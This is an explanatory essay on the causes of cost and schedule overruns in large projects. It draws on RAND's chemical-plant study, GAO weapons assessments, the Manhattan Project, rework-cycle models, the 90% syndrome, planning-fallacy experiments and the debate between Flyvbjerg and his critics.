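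Merrow and colleagues did not expect the flow equations to matter as much as they did. These equations describe how much heat and material passes through each part of a plant, and engineers use them to size the equipment. The researchers suspect that the position of a new step is important. If only the last of ten steps is new, engineers can get almost all the equations from experience. If the first step is new, they have to guess what will flow into the other nine, and may be unable to predict how even those familiar steps will behave.

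They also expected new links between proven steps to cause trouble at start-up, as when Ariane 5's engineers connected an old guidance unit to a new rocket. Counting these links improved neither prediction. The output analysis covered only 43 plants, so it could have missed a modest effect, and chemical engineers may be good at joining standard equipment. Still, the result suggests that in this industry an untried part was riskier than an untried combination of proven ones.

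There are reasons to be cautious about the high percentages. Merrow and colleagues tried many versions of the formulas and tested the chosen ones on the same plants they had used to build them, which usually makes a formula look more accurate than it will be on new cases. The companies also rated their difficulties with impurities after the plants were complete, when they knew how the projects had turned out. Merrow and colleagues warned against applying the exact numbers to other plants.

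The formula also does not separate hidden subproblems from listed tasks that cost more than planned. The researchers describe "design creep", in which engineers discover requirements as the design advances. They may find that the plant needs another cleaning step, which would be a hidden subproblem, or that a vessel already on the list needs a more expensive alloy. Both raise the final cost and count equally in the ratio.

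The study does show that planners can often tell early that a project will probably far exceed its estimate, even when they cannot name the cause, because the share of unproven technology is visible on the first diagram of the plant. An earlier survey, *A Review of Cost Estimation in New Technologies* (Merrow, Chapel and Worthing, 1979), also found that innovation was among the main sources of estimating error in every type of system it covered.

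### Starting before the technology is ready

In 2007 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported that costs had risen by 32.3 percent in weapons programmes that began development with immature technologies, against 2.6 percent in those that began with mature ones. Only 16 percent of the systems had fully mature technologies at the start, so the second group was much smaller than the first. The groups may also have differed in ambition, since a programme that needs no new technology is probably easier in other ways too.

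The link looks weaker in later work. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2019) examined 17 programmes and associated three practices with significantly lower cost and schedule growth. One was demonstrating every critical technology in nearly final form before development began. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions Annual Assessment* (2020) covered 21 programmes and no longer found a statistically significant link for that practice.

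Two design practices remained on the 2020 list. Unit costs fell by 13.1 percent in programmes that completed a preliminary design review before development and rose by 33.6 percent in those that did not. Programmes that had released at least 90 percent of their drawings by a later review also did better. The third practice was to test a prototype of the whole system by that later review. Schedules grew by 13.3 percent in programmes that did so and by 43.2 percent in the rest. This fits the lesson of Ariane 5 better than RAND's result does, because a whole-system prototype can show early how the parts behave together.

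None of these comparisons proves that the practice caused the improvement, and the estimates vary. The 2020 gap between programmes with and without an early design review was 46.7 percentage points for unit cost and 34.7 for schedule. Nextgov's *More reality checks could help keep DOD programs on time* (2022) reported GAO's figures for the same practice as 36 and 31 percent.

Between 2018 and 2025, 40 programmes joined a faster route for buying weapons, which is supposed to deliver results within five years. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that 18 of them started with immature technologies. Of the eight such programmes still on the route, seven have technologies that need further development. GAO generally counts a technology as mature at level 7 of a nine-level readiness scale, and some of these began at level 3 or 4. GAO contrasts them with the F-15EX fighter, which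 started at level 7 or above and went into full production within five years. It is a new version of an aircraft that first flew in 1972, so its designers faced few of the unknowns of a first-of-a-kind effort.

A readiness rating also depends on someone having listed the right technologies. GAO found that 11 programmes had joined the fast route since 2018 without identifying any critical technologies. For one of these, the XM30 infantry vehicle, the Army did not identify them until seven years later, when it judged several of them immature.

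### Do later copies cost less?

The second team to build something can plan for the problems that surprised the first. The operators of Hanford's next two reactors knew about xenon from the start. Costs also fall as workers get practice. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright observed that the labour needed for each aeroplane fell by about 20 percent every time total production doubled. At that rate, if the first takes 100 hours, the second takes 80, the fourth 64 and the eighth about 51.

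*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) found that later US nuclear plants of a given design cost more, not less, than the first ones. More than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 came from sources other than reactor hardware, such as supervising workers. Safety rules explained only part of the later increase in the cost of containment buildings.

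France had stable rules and standard reactor designs, but Grubler (2010), in *The Costs of the French Nuclear Scale-Up*, found that construction costs still rose substantially, even after adjusting for inflation. Regulation and changing designs therefore do not seem enough to explain rising nuclear costs. South Korea's costs fell as it built more reactors, so rising costs do not seem unavoidable in nuclear power.

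A new nuclear plant may reuse an existing reactor design on different ground, with a different workforce and different suppliers, and experience from the last site helps only with what the two sites share. If each plant costs more than the last, that also doesn't necessarily mean it had more hidden subproblems. Hiring more supervisors, for example, makes a known task more expensive, and experience with reactor physics won't make that task cheaper.

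### Spare tubes and parallel designs

The Manhattan Project succeeded despite its surprises, partly because its managers had paid for more than their plans required. At Hanford, scientists calculated that they needed 1,500 tubes of uranium fuel, but DuPont's engineers built about 2,000. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, some scientists objected to the company's "excessive caution".

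When xenon stopped the reactor, the operators could fill the extra tubes to produce enough neutrons to make up for those the xenon absorbed. The Hanford site's *Projects & Facilities* puts the number added at 504. Physics Today's *Notes on Hanford reactor start up* reports that the power steadied at around 1,950 tubes, which left only about 50 in reserve. The first irradiated fuel came out on Christmas Day 1944, three months after the shutdown.

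Physics Today credits the one-third margin to Hood Worthington of DuPont and calls it normal practice in chemical engineering, while the Los Alamos Daily Post credits his colleague George Graves. If the margin was a routine allowance, the engineers could be ready for xenon without foreseeing it, just by assuming that a new reactor might need more fuel than the calculations showed.

Spare capacity helps when more of the same thing will solve the problem. It would not have saved the plutonium gun, because a slightly longer barrel would have done little about the neutrons from plutonium-240. The project relied instead on a second design, implosion, which a small group at Los Alamos had been studying since 1943. In implosion, explosives arranged around a ball of plutonium squeeze it from all sides, much faster than a gun can fire, so a stray neutron has less time to start the chain reaction too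 early. When the gun failed, J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, reorganised most of the work around implosion. Los Alamos tested the design successfully in July 1945, a year after giving up the plutonium gun.

The project had also built separate plants to enrich uranium for a different bomb, which could still use a gun. It tried several enrichment methods at once. In 1945 the operators fed the output of one plant into another, so no single method had to do all the enrichment.

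If three parallel routes each have a 50 percent chance of working and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 percent. But independence is hard to achieve, as the cable fire at Browns Ferry showed. The plutonium gun and the implosion bomb were separate designs, but both needed plutonium from Hanford. If xenon had kept the reactor there from running, both would have lacked plutonium. The uranium bomb would still have been possible, because its material came from Oak Ridge.

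Parallel work also has to begin before anyone knows whether it will be necessary. Los Alamos had been researching implosion for more than a year when Segrè's measurements came in, and a team starting from nothing in July 1944 would have been much further from a test. Starting early means that some of the money goes to routes that turn out to be unnecessary. The Manhattan Project spent about $2 billion in 1940s dollars, and its leaders accepted the waste because they were in a hurry and the government would pay. Few projects have a budget like that, but those that can't afford a complete second design may still be able to afford some spare tubes.

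## How can a project be 90 percent done for half its life?

The operators at Hanford knew within a day that something was wrong, because the reactor stopped. Most mistakes take longer to notice. If an engineer puts the wrong dimension on a drawing, the drawing still looks finished, and the progress report lists it as finished. The engineer may not discover the mistake until months later, when a part made from the drawing does not fit. Someone then has to redo the drawing, the part, and perhaps other drawings that used the same dimension.

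If the plan sets aside no time for this work, it is a hidden subproblem like the clinic's two months of repairs.

### Cooper's rework cycle

In *The rework cycle* (1993), Kenneth Cooper pictured a project as pools of work connected by pipes. He was a consultant at Pugh-Roberts Associates, a firm that simulated large engineering projects for its clients.

At the start, every task is in the pool of work to be done. As people complete tasks, correct work moves into a pool of work that is really done and stays there. The rest moves into a pool of undiscovered rework, which is work reported as finished that contains errors or omissions nobody has noticed yet. When a test or a later stage of the project exposes an error, the faulty work moves to a fourth pool, known rework. Someone then redoes it, and if the new version is also wrong, it returns to the pool of undiscovered rework.

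Suppose a fraction r of the work in every pass needs redoing. With 100 tasks and an r of 0.4, the team does 100 tasks, then redoes 40, then 16, then about 6, and so on. For N tasks, the sum is

total work = N + rN + r²N + … = N / (1 − r)

The 100 tasks therefore take as much work as 167. At an r of 0.5 they take as much as 200, and at 0.6, 250. The total rises faster as r approaches 1, so a small improvement in accuracy saves the most work on projects with the highest r.

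A month later, Cooper published estimates from dozens of development projects in a follow-up article, also called *The Rework Cycle* (1993). The table converts his counts of rework rounds into values of r and total work.

| Type of project | Full rounds of rework | r | Work needed for 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial software | Few to 1.5 | Up to 0.6 | Up to 250 |
| Design of large construction projects | 0.5 to 2.5 | 0.33 to 0.71 | 150 to 350 |
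| Electronic systems | 1 to 9 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 200 to 1,000 |
| Military aerospace design | Usually 4 or more | 0.8 or more | 500 or more |

These figures are probably too high for a typical project because, as Cooper acknowledged, managers rarely hire consultants for projects that run smoothly. The last column compares the total work with the work in a single perfect pass, not with the budget, so it does not show overruns. A manager whose last project needed several rounds of rework may have budgeted for some rework this time.

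Construction records give much lower figures. *Measuring the Impact of Rework on Construction Cost Performance*, which drew on 359 projects, reports that the direct cost of rework is often about 5 percent of construction cost. In *Capturing rework costs in projects*, Love and Sohal (2003) found that rework cost 3.15 percent of contract value in one project and 2.4 percent in another. The gap is smaller than it looks, because Cooper counted design revisions for power plants and warships that cost over $1 billion each. Redrawing a pipe is much cheaper than moving one, so engineers can redraw a design several times without adding much to the cost of construction.

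### Why the progress report stalls

The formula gives the amount of work but not its timing. The delay before anyone finds an error makes a progress report misleading.

Suppose a team plans to finish 100 tasks in ten months, at ten a month. Half the tasks contain an error, which the team discovers seven months after completing the task. Each repair takes two months. For simplicity, assume every repair works the first time and the team has enough people to make repairs without slowing the other work.

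| End of month | Reported as finished | Actually right | Undiscovered rework | Known rework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 10 | 90 | 55 | 35 | 10 |
| 12 | 90 | 65 | 25 | 10 |
| 14 | 90 | 75 | 15 | 10 |
| 16 | 90 | 85 | 5 | 10 |
| 17 | 90 | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| 19 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Reported progress reaches 90 percent in month ten, when the team had planned to finish, and stays there for seven months. During that time, the team corrects five tasks a month but also finds five more errors a month, so reported progress does not change. The project ends after nineteen months. If some of the repairs were also faulty, the last few percent would take even longer.

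Cooper described a similar case, in which a client's development effort with 1,000 staff seemed to be between two thirds and three quarters complete, and a year later seemed to have made no progress. The client called it the "Lost Year". Cooper estimated that real progress rose from about 30 percent to about 60 percent during that year, while reported progress stayed near 70 percent.

Cooper measured real progress as the hours spent so far divided by the hours the project eventually took. This is reasonable, but nobody can calculate it until the project is over. It also doesn't isolate errors. If every listed task took longer than expected, real progress by this measure would be lower than reported progress, even if nobody made a mistake.

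A manager can estimate r during a project by counting revisions. If engineers revised 500 drawings once and then had to revise 350 of them again, r for the first round of revisions was 0.7. Cooper found that errors typically went undiscovered for between a quarter and three quarters of the time scheduled for the original design. In his simulations, finding errors sooner saved the most time on projects of middling quality. It saved less when quality was very low, because the people redoing the work were likely to get it wrong again. He reports that one client reduced its total time and cost by testing much earlier, though he gives no figures.

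A long delay also lets errors spread, because people build on faulty work before they know it is faulty. Ford and Sterman (1999), in a working paper called *Overcoming the 90% Syndrome*, combine a team's own errors with the ones it inherits:

p = pᵢ + pₑ − pᵢpₑ

Here pᵢ is the chance that a task needs rework because of the team's own mistake, and pₑ is the chance that it needs rework because of something the team received from others. The last term avoids counting a task twice if it has both problems. If programmers get 20 percent of their tasks wrong and 25 percent of the tasks rely on a faulty specification, 40 percent need rework. If both rates stayed the same on every pass, 100 tasks would take as much work as 167 done without error, compared with 125 if the programmers' own mistakes were the only problem. Late repairs also tend to be more expensive. Ford and Sterman cite a 1976 finding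 by Barry Boehm that the cost of rework rises about tenfold with each project phase in which an error goes unnoticed.

### Two late computer chips

Ford and Sterman wanted to explain the 90% syndrome, a stall near the end of a project that roughly doubles its length. A senior manager told them that his company's products took, on average, 225 percent of the projected time.

The published version of *Overcoming the 90% Syndrome* (Ford and Sterman, 2003) describes Rattlesnake, the paper's name for a chip project at a leading semiconductor firm. The schedule allowed 34 weeks for a single pass from product definition to production, with no time for rework. At the deadline, the team appeared to have completed 79 percent of the work. Then tests of the prototype revealed major problems, so the engineers revised the design and built a second prototype. Testing it revealed more problems, which led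 to another round of changes. The project finished in week 81.

The engineers probably expected the tests to find faults. Ford and Sterman note that experienced managers expect to repeat work, but often have to plan with "stretch objectives" because their superiors believe ambitious targets keep people motivated. When a firm leaves rework out of the schedule for this reason, the people doing the work may have known all along that the schedule was too short.

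To study the pattern, Ford and Sterman built a computer model of a project with several phases, such as product definition, design and testing. Workers complete tasks, check them and release them to the next phase. The checks miss some errors, which workers in a later phase may find and send back. Workers from both phases then have to agree on a solution before anyone can redo the work. The researchers assumed there were always enough staff, so that any delay would come from how the phases depended on one another.

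Another input to the model is how much of each phase people can do before the previous one is complete. Ford and Sterman asked staff at the chip firm about this. The marketing representative and the product architect thought the designers could start when few specifications were ready, but the designers thought they needed most of them.

The researchers tested the model on another of the firm's chips, which they call Python. Its team planned to take 39 weeks and took 69. The team had completed 73 percent of the work by the original deadline, but progress then slowed from 1.8 percent a week to 0.9. The model's simulation closely matched the project's actual progress.

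This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Ford and Sterman knew how the project had gone when they chose the model's settings, and they judged the match by comparing two curves. They conclude that the dependencies between phases can produce the syndrome on their own. But the simulated plan also overestimated productivity and assumed one design release, whereas the real team split the chip into two parts after work began. The gap between the simulated plan and the simulated result therefore includes planned tasks that took longer than expected and a change of plan, as well as rework.

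### Overlapping phases and schedule pressure

Firms often try to save time by starting one phase before the previous one is finished. In Ford and Sterman's simulations, increasing the overlap by half shortened the project by 22 percent. Increasing it again by the same amount saved only another 6 percent, and further increases saved almost nothing. The first increase also raised the errors left in the finished product from 5 percent of the project's tasks to 6.7 percent.

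Some of the loss of quality in the model follows from Ford and Sterman's assumption that people catch fewer errors as overlap increases. They assumed this because they had seen engineers under pressure skimp on checks, and one told them that his team did not have time to analyse how a part might fail before building the first prototype. The interviews make the assumption plausible, but the simulations can't confirm it.

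With more overlap, total work fell from 1.55 to 1.27 times the original number of tasks, although one might expect hurried teams to redo more. Ford and Sterman explain that errors travel further before anyone finds them, so sending each one back to its source takes longer. Counting on this reduction in a real project would be risky, since it depends on how the model represents those returns.

According to *The $2,000 hour* (Cooper, 1994), managers who try to catch up through overtime, pressure on individuals or rapid hiring can delay a late project further. In the rework cycle, tired or inexperienced workers complete more tasks but get a larger share of them wrong.

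### The liars' club

Sometimes an engineer knows about an error and keeps quiet. This makes the progress report just as wrong as undiscovered rework does.

*The Liar's Club* (Ford and Sterman, 2003) describes weekly meetings at a large defence contractor that were known by that name. Every team leader hid that their part was late and hoped somebody else would have to admit a delay first. Once someone did, the schedule would slip, and the others could use the extra time to solve their own problems without taking any blame.

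The researchers compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting in a way that leaves the group worse off. Cooperation usually gives the best result for everyone in that dilemma, but here the engineers "cooperate" by keeping one another's secrets, which hurts the project. Working with the same colleagues for years makes it easier for them to keep the arrangement going and to punish anyone who breaks it.

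Ford and Sterman simulated the Python project twice, once with engineers reporting every error they found and once with the definition, design and prototype teams hiding all of them.

| | No errors hidden | All errors hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing week (planned: 39) | About 62 | About 77 |
| Total work, as a share of the original tasks | 134% | 200% |
| Errors left in the product, as a share of the original tasks | Less than 1% | 6.8% |
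| Time saved by 50% more overlap | Almost 30 weeks | 11 weeks |

When teams hid the errors they found, the project appeared to be ahead of the version in which they reported them for most of the original schedule. Later, reported progress fell for ten weeks as the final tests exposed the hidden errors.

The simulated project finished about 23 weeks late even with no concealment. Hiding errors added another 15 weeks, so concealment caused less than half of the total delay in the simulation. The 1999 working paper put the added delay at 11 weeks, which suggests how much the result depends on the model's settings. Ford and Sterman assumed that engineers hid half the errors they found, in order to match the real project. They thought this was realistic based on their interviews, but nobody had counted the hidden errors.

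Secrecy can also hide a problem that no team caused alone. Early in one car project, the electrical systems together needed twice as much power as the alternator could supply. Each team could have known its own system's demand without realising the total was too high. Ford and Sterman point out that nobody could solve the problem until all the teams knew about it.

### When every task disturbs the others

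A project can also stall without anyone making an error. Huberman and Wilkinson (2004), in *Performance Variability and Project Dynamics*, modelled projects in which progress on one task creates work on another. They list the work remaining on each task at time t as x(t), and multiply it by a table of numbers, A, to get the work remaining one step later:

x(t + 1) = A x(t)

In one example, a team is writing a program with three parts: a user interface, a database front end and a network layer. If the parts were independent, they would have 65, 60 and 70 percent of their work left after a week. But each part also forces changes to the other two, so the amounts left are 90, 97 and 84 percent.

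In the long run, the remaining work is multiplied each week by a constant factor, λ, the largest eigenvalue of A. If λ is 0.90, it takes about 28 weeks to get down to 5 percent of the work. At 0.95 it takes about 58 weeks, and at 0.98 about 148. If λ is 1 or more, the work never runs out. When every task affects every other, λ tends to grow in proportion to the number of tasks. It grows much more slowly if managers divide the project among small teams whose work rarely affects other teams.

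Real projects have good and bad weeks, so Huberman and Wilkinson let the numbers in A vary at random. A bad week multiplies the remaining work, and several in a row compound. If the variation is small, finishing times cluster around the average. If it exceeds a threshold, finishing times become heavy-tailed, meaning that a few projects take far longer than most, which makes finishing times hard to forecast. The threshold is lower for projects with more tasks or a λ closer to 1.

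One study simulated the design of a car's interior with ten connected parts, such as the seats and the instrument panel. It ran the simulation 10,000 times at each of several levels of variation. At the lowest level shown, the fitted curve implies that half the projects finish within about 110 weeks and one in twenty takes more than 126. At the highest, half finish within about 191 weeks and one in twenty takes more than about 325.

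Nobody compared these times with how long real car interiors took. The researchers surveyed people, who rated the links between parts as strong, medium or weak, and then converted the ratings into numbers. The choice of numbers matters a great deal. In one of the paper's examples, where λ is 0.87, raising every number in the table by 15 percent turns a project that finishes into one that never does. The model shows how ordinary interactions could cause long delays, but not how often they do.

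### How far can we trust the models?

Cooper wrote that repeated use had proved his model "numerically accurate". He had unusual access to large projects, but his firm also sold the simulations, and his article includes no set of forecasts to check against later results. His clients included several law firms, and an expert in a dispute about a late project works backwards from a known delay, which is much easier than predicting one.

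Lyneis and Ford (2007), in *System dynamics applied to project management*, call project management one of the most successful uses of system dynamics. Their measures of success include new theory, the number of applications, consulting revenue and value to clients, but not the accuracy of forecasts. *A Hybrid Agent-Based and System Dynamics Framework for Modelling Project Execution* (2025) still uses the approach, applying it to early-stage research.

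*Impact of Software Requirement Volatility Pattern on Project Dynamics* (2011) reports a more open test. It adapts an older model by Abdel-Hamid and Madnick to a software project in which the customer kept asking for changes. The model reproduced the project's general pattern quite well but overestimated the number of staff. It also left out an interruption to the usual flow of work and spread the customer's changes smoothly over time, although they had arrived in batches. As with Python, this was one project, and the researchers set the model's values to fit it.

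A good fit is weaker evidence for an explanation when several causes can produce the same curve. Suppose that the team in the earlier example of 100 tasks makes no errors, but discovers five new tasks every month from month eight to month seventeen, and that each new task takes two months. The team again finishes in month nineteen, and the share of known tasks completed stays between 91 and 94 percent from month ten to month seventeen. A manager who saw only the progress report could easily mistake this project for the one full of errors.

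### Errors and new requirements

Cooper's definition of undiscovered rework includes omissions. If the clinic's supplier reports a booking screen as finished but it has no way to cancel an appointment, the screen counts as undiscovered rework. Training the receptionists doesn't count if nobody listed that task, because nobody has reported it as finished.

Ford and Sterman's model has a similar limit. In it, a customer who changes a specification can force engineers to redo tasks, but the number of tasks in the project stays fixed. Abdel-Hamid (1988), in *Understanding the "90% Syndrome" in Software Project Management*, made more allowance for missing work. In his simulation of a NASA software project, the syndrome arose because people both underestimated the project and could not see clearly how much they had done. Ford and Sterman object that some projects stall even when everyone knows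 their size from the start. Both explanations can hold, since a project can contain both forgotten tasks and faulty ones.

In practice, new requirements seem to cause rework, as mistakes do. Love and Sohal found that the main causes of rework in the two construction projects they studied were changes requested by clients and users, along with errors and omissions in the contract documents. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (2026) likewise attributes rework both to mistakes on site and to change orders from the design and management team. Some of the work counted as rework may therefore have been correct when it was first done.

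The arithmetic of the rework cycle can be extended to include tasks that nobody had listed. Suppose each completed task leads, on average, to r tasks' worth of rework and reveals g new tasks. The total becomes

total work = N / (1 − r − g)

If four in ten completed tasks have to be redone and no new ones appear, r is 0.4 and 100 tasks take as much work as 167. If every ten completed tasks also reveal one new task, g is 0.1 and the total rises to 200. If r and g add up to 1, the project never gets closer to completion, as in Hartree's law.

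## How much of an overrun do hidden subproblems explain?

Hidden subproblems caused all of the first clinic's delay and none of the second's. Records from real projects rarely show the cause of a delay this clearly, and many researchers who study overruns favour other explanations.

Suppose a third clinic also takes fifteen months instead of ten. Its staff may have listed every task but underestimated how long each would take. The manager may have expected fifteen months but promised ten so that the board would approve the project. Or the doctors may have changed the project's scope by deciding halfway through that they also wanted video appointments.

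Changes of scope are the hardest of these to tell apart from discoveries. *Cost overruns in Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes them as design changes that nobody predicted, which would also cover many hidden subproblems. Extra work counts as a discovery only if the project needed it for its original purpose. The clinic had to copy the records to replace its old software, but it didn't have to add video appointments.

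### Students who finished late

Psychologists have studied optimism most closely, usually with students. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked students when they would finish various tasks, then checked when they finished.

| Task | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by the predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 29.7% |
| Academic work due to be done within a week | 5.8 | 10.7 | 37.1% |
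| Other jobs, such as fixing a bicycle | 5.0 | 9.2 | 42.5% |
| School project planned for the next two weeks | 6.0 | 7.1 | 43.6% |
| One-hour computer tutorial | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29.3% |

The averages for the first four tasks leave out work that was still unfinished when the researchers last checked, so they understate the delays.

The thesis students also predicted when they would finish if everything went "as poorly as it possibly could". These dates were 48.6 days away on average, and fewer than half of the students finished by their own date, which fits Hofstadter's law. A student imagining the worst can include only the problems that come to mind, but the students may also have found it hard to imagine working as slowly as they did.

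To see what people think about when they predict, the researchers asked 78 students to speak their thoughts aloud. On average, 71 percent of a student's thoughts were about plans for doing the work, only 3 percent were about problems that might come up, and 1 percent were about past problems. This fits the finding by Wiese and her colleagues that people imagine an idealised sequence of steps.

The students were not seeking approval for a budget, but they might still have wanted to look diligent. In the study of week-long tasks, the researchers therefore told some of them that the purpose was to check the accuracy of their predictions. Those students were just as optimistic as the others. People can evidently underestimate their work without meaning to deceive anyone, though this does not show that railway planners are equally honest.

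### A one-hour job that ran a day late

These experiments mostly cannot distinguish unplanned tasks from slow ones, because the researchers recorded when students finished but not what they did in the meantime. A student whose thesis was three weeks late may have had to run an unplanned analysis, written slowly, or spent the time on another course.

The computer tutorial is more informative. It took about an hour, and 123 students could do it at any time between the next day and a deadline one or two weeks away. According to the computer's records, students who received no special instructions finished 1.3 days later than they had predicted. Even a second, hidden hour of work would not explain a delay of more than a day.

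The deadlines explain much more. Students given one week to do the tutorial finished after 4.3 days on average, and students given two weeks finished after 9.1. Buehler and colleagues assigned the deadlines at random and the work was identical, so the second group must have spent the extra time, nearly five days, on something other than the tutorial. The earlier formula for an overrun doesn't include time spent waiting to begin.

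People can therefore be late without any hidden subproblems, but this may not apply as well to large projects. A contractor with 200 workers on site has already started, and has to pay them whether or not the next step is ready. A student loses no money by putting off an hour's work, so procrastination is a better explanation for a late essay than for a railway with a 45 percent cost overrun.

The researchers also tried to remove the bias. One group of students recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished such assignments, and then described how the same thing could happen this time. On average, they predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0. But a typical prediction still missed by 1.9 days, compared with 1.8 for students who had received no such help. More students were now too pessimistic, which offset the optimists in the average.

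### Why Flyvbjerg blames the planners

Bent Flyvbjerg, an Oxford professor who studies very large projects, is the best-known critic of the view that surprises cause overruns. In 2002 he, Holm and Buhl published a study of 258 transport projects worth $90 billion. Costs exceeded estimates by an average of 45 percent for rail, 34 percent for bridges and tunnels, and 20 percent for roads, according to *How Planners Deal with Uncomfortable Knowledge* (2013).

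Flyvbjerg attributes these overruns to two kinds of bias. One is the optimism of the planning fallacy, and the other is what he calls strategic misrepresentation, in which planners knowingly understate the cost so that their project will win funding over its competitors. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) summarises the difference as self-deception versus lying. The incentives to lie are strong, because a politician who promotes a railway as cheap has often left office by the time its full cost is known.

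Builders usually give other reasons for overruns, such as bad ground, bad weather or design changes. *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019), by Flyvbjerg and three colleagues, accepts that all of these contribute but argues that they are not the root cause, since planners know such things happen and could allow for them. On this account, bias leads planners to underestimate the amount of work. The missing work then turns up during construction as a change of scope, and the budget has no money for it.

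The report tests this against the idea that planners are honest but unlucky. If they were, it argues, estimates would be too high about as often as too low, and would improve as planners learned from their mistakes. But 96 percent of nuclear projects went over budget, by 134 percent on average, and the overruns have not shrunk over the decades.

The first of these tests does little to rule out hidden subproblems. Planners may overestimate or underestimate how long a listed task will take, but a task missing from the list can only add work. Planners sometimes list unnecessary tasks too, but if they forget more than they needlessly include, most projects will run over even when their time estimates for the listed tasks are unbiased.

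Hidden subproblems don't explain the lack of improvement as easily. Planners who cannot name the next surprise can still see that each of the last fifty projects had one, and set some money aside. An industry that keeps leaving that money out is either not learning or has reasons not to. Nuclear plants also became more expensive for reasons unrelated to forecasting, such as heavier supervision, so estimates may have lagged behind rising costs, but planners could have noticed that trend too.

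These tests can't separate optimism from lying, because both produce estimates that are too low. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors think optimism matters more where political pressure is weak, and lying matters more where it is strong. That seems plausible, but telling them apart would require knowing what the planners privately believed.

### Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui's reply

Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui attacked the 2002 study in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era* (2018). They argue that explaining overruns as either error or lying is a false choice, because it ignores how governments actually buy large infrastructure. TransportXtra's *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns* quotes their description of two schools of thought. "Evolutionists" think that overruns come from changes in a project's scope and definition between the first proposal and completion. "Psycho-strategists",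 such as Flyvbjerg, attribute them to bias and deception.

Evolutionists see the first estimate as a price for a rough idea. A government that approves "a railway to the airport" has not yet chosen the route, the number of stations or the depth of the tunnels. The finished railway may cost more because people gradually worked out what they were building.

The argument became bitter. Flyvbjerg and thirteen co-authors replied in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (2018), listing what they considered 14 serious statistical errors in the critique. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui answered in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era* (2019) that the evidence for the planning fallacy rests on "methodological artifacts". Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues then complained in *On de-bunking “Fake News” in the post-truth era* (2019) that their critics had silently corrected one of the errors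 and ignored the other 13.

The corrected passage had recommended measuring the uncertainty of an estimate by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely results spread around their average. Flyvbjerg and colleagues object that this suggests overruns and underruns are equally likely, whereas a few projects overrun enormously and hardly any come in far below budget. They are right, but the shape of the distribution does not show what the extra money was spent on.

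### Where they disagree about facts

Some of the dispute is about which baseline figure to compare the final cost with. Flyvbjerg uses the estimate at the time of the decision to build. Critics often prefer the contract price, which is set later, when the design is more complete.

The choice of which estimate to measure from can determine whether a project has an overrun at all. *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (2013) found that Dutch projects cost 16.5 percent more on average than estimated at the decision to build, but that most cost less than expected during construction itself. For example, if a road is estimated at €100 million when the government approves it and €120 million when construction begins, and it finally costs €117 million, a researcher can correctly report either a 17 percent overrun since approval or a 2.5 percent saving since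 construction began.

The Dutch result also means that surprises on the building site, such as a buried cable, cannot explain the average overrun in that country. Hidden subproblems could still emerge during design. Engineers who work out the details of a bridge may realise that it needs stronger foundations, much as the designers of RAND's pioneer plants kept finding new requirements. But costs could also rise at this stage because planners add features they had wanted all along, or because the honest estimate comes out only once the project is safe from cancellation. The Dutch paper calls such increases "salami-tactics" when they are deliberate.

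### Where they disagree about the word "cause"

The rest of the dispute would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Suppose that workers digging a tunnel break into an unmapped cave, and filling it costs €20 million. The budget has nothing set aside for surprises, so the tunnel overruns by €20 million. There would have been no overrun if the cave hadn't been there, or if the budget had included an extra €20 million.

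Flyvbjerg calls the missing allowance the root cause because the planners could have done something about it. An evolutionist would point to the cave because it changed the work. The two can agree about everything that happened in the tunnel. Flyvbjerg comes close to saying so in *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022), which describes changes of scope as an intermediate stage between bias and overrun, since an intermediate stage is also a cause.

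The two answers are useful for different things, which a little arithmetic makes clear. Let h be the time a project spends on hidden subproblems and a the allowance in its plan. If everything else goes as expected,

overrun = h − a

If h turns out to be 0, 3 and 9 months in three projects planned with no allowance, they overrun by 4 months on average. If each plan had included a 4-month allowance, the first project would have finished 4 months early, the second 1 month early and the third 5 months late, for an average overrun of zero.

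So Flyvbjerg explains well why the average overrun is above zero, but he explains less well why the third project took so much longer than the first, since both plans had the same bias. The allowance also did not remove any work, and the three teams still spent 12 months on tasks that nobody had listed. Similarly, the tutorial students who thought about their past experience showed no bias on average, but their errors were as large as before.

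This matters in practice because the remedies differ. A larger allowance makes the budget more realistic, while drilling test holes along the route might reveal the cave before tunnelling reaches it. Planners also need some basis for choosing a value for a. Someone planning an ordinary road can look up what happened on hundreds of others (a method called reference-class forecasting), but DuPont's engineers had no earlier production reactors to consult when they added their spare tubes.

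### Why asking the people involved is not enough

An obvious way to find out is to ask project managers what went wrong and count the answers. In *Reasons for Software Effort Estimation Error* (2004), Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold examined how well this works. At one software company, they interviewed employees in different roles, collected written reports on 68 completed projects, and looked for statistical links between the projects' characteristics and their estimation errors.

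The reasons depended on who gave them and how the researchers collected them. People tended to blame inaccurate estimates on things outside their control, but credited accurate ones to their skill or experience. A survey of project managers alone will therefore probably overcount surprises and demanding clients, and undercount careless estimates.

In the tutorial experiment, students who finished late rated the reason as more temporary, and more specific to this kind of assignment, than students who finished on time rated theirs. Some of the late students may have been right. But a planner who sees each delay as a one-off has little reason to allow for another, even after many delays.

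If a manager would blame an overrun on "unforeseen problems" whether or not there were any, finding that phrase in the manager's report is poor evidence for hidden subproblems. It is not evidence against them either, because such a manager will sometimes be right.

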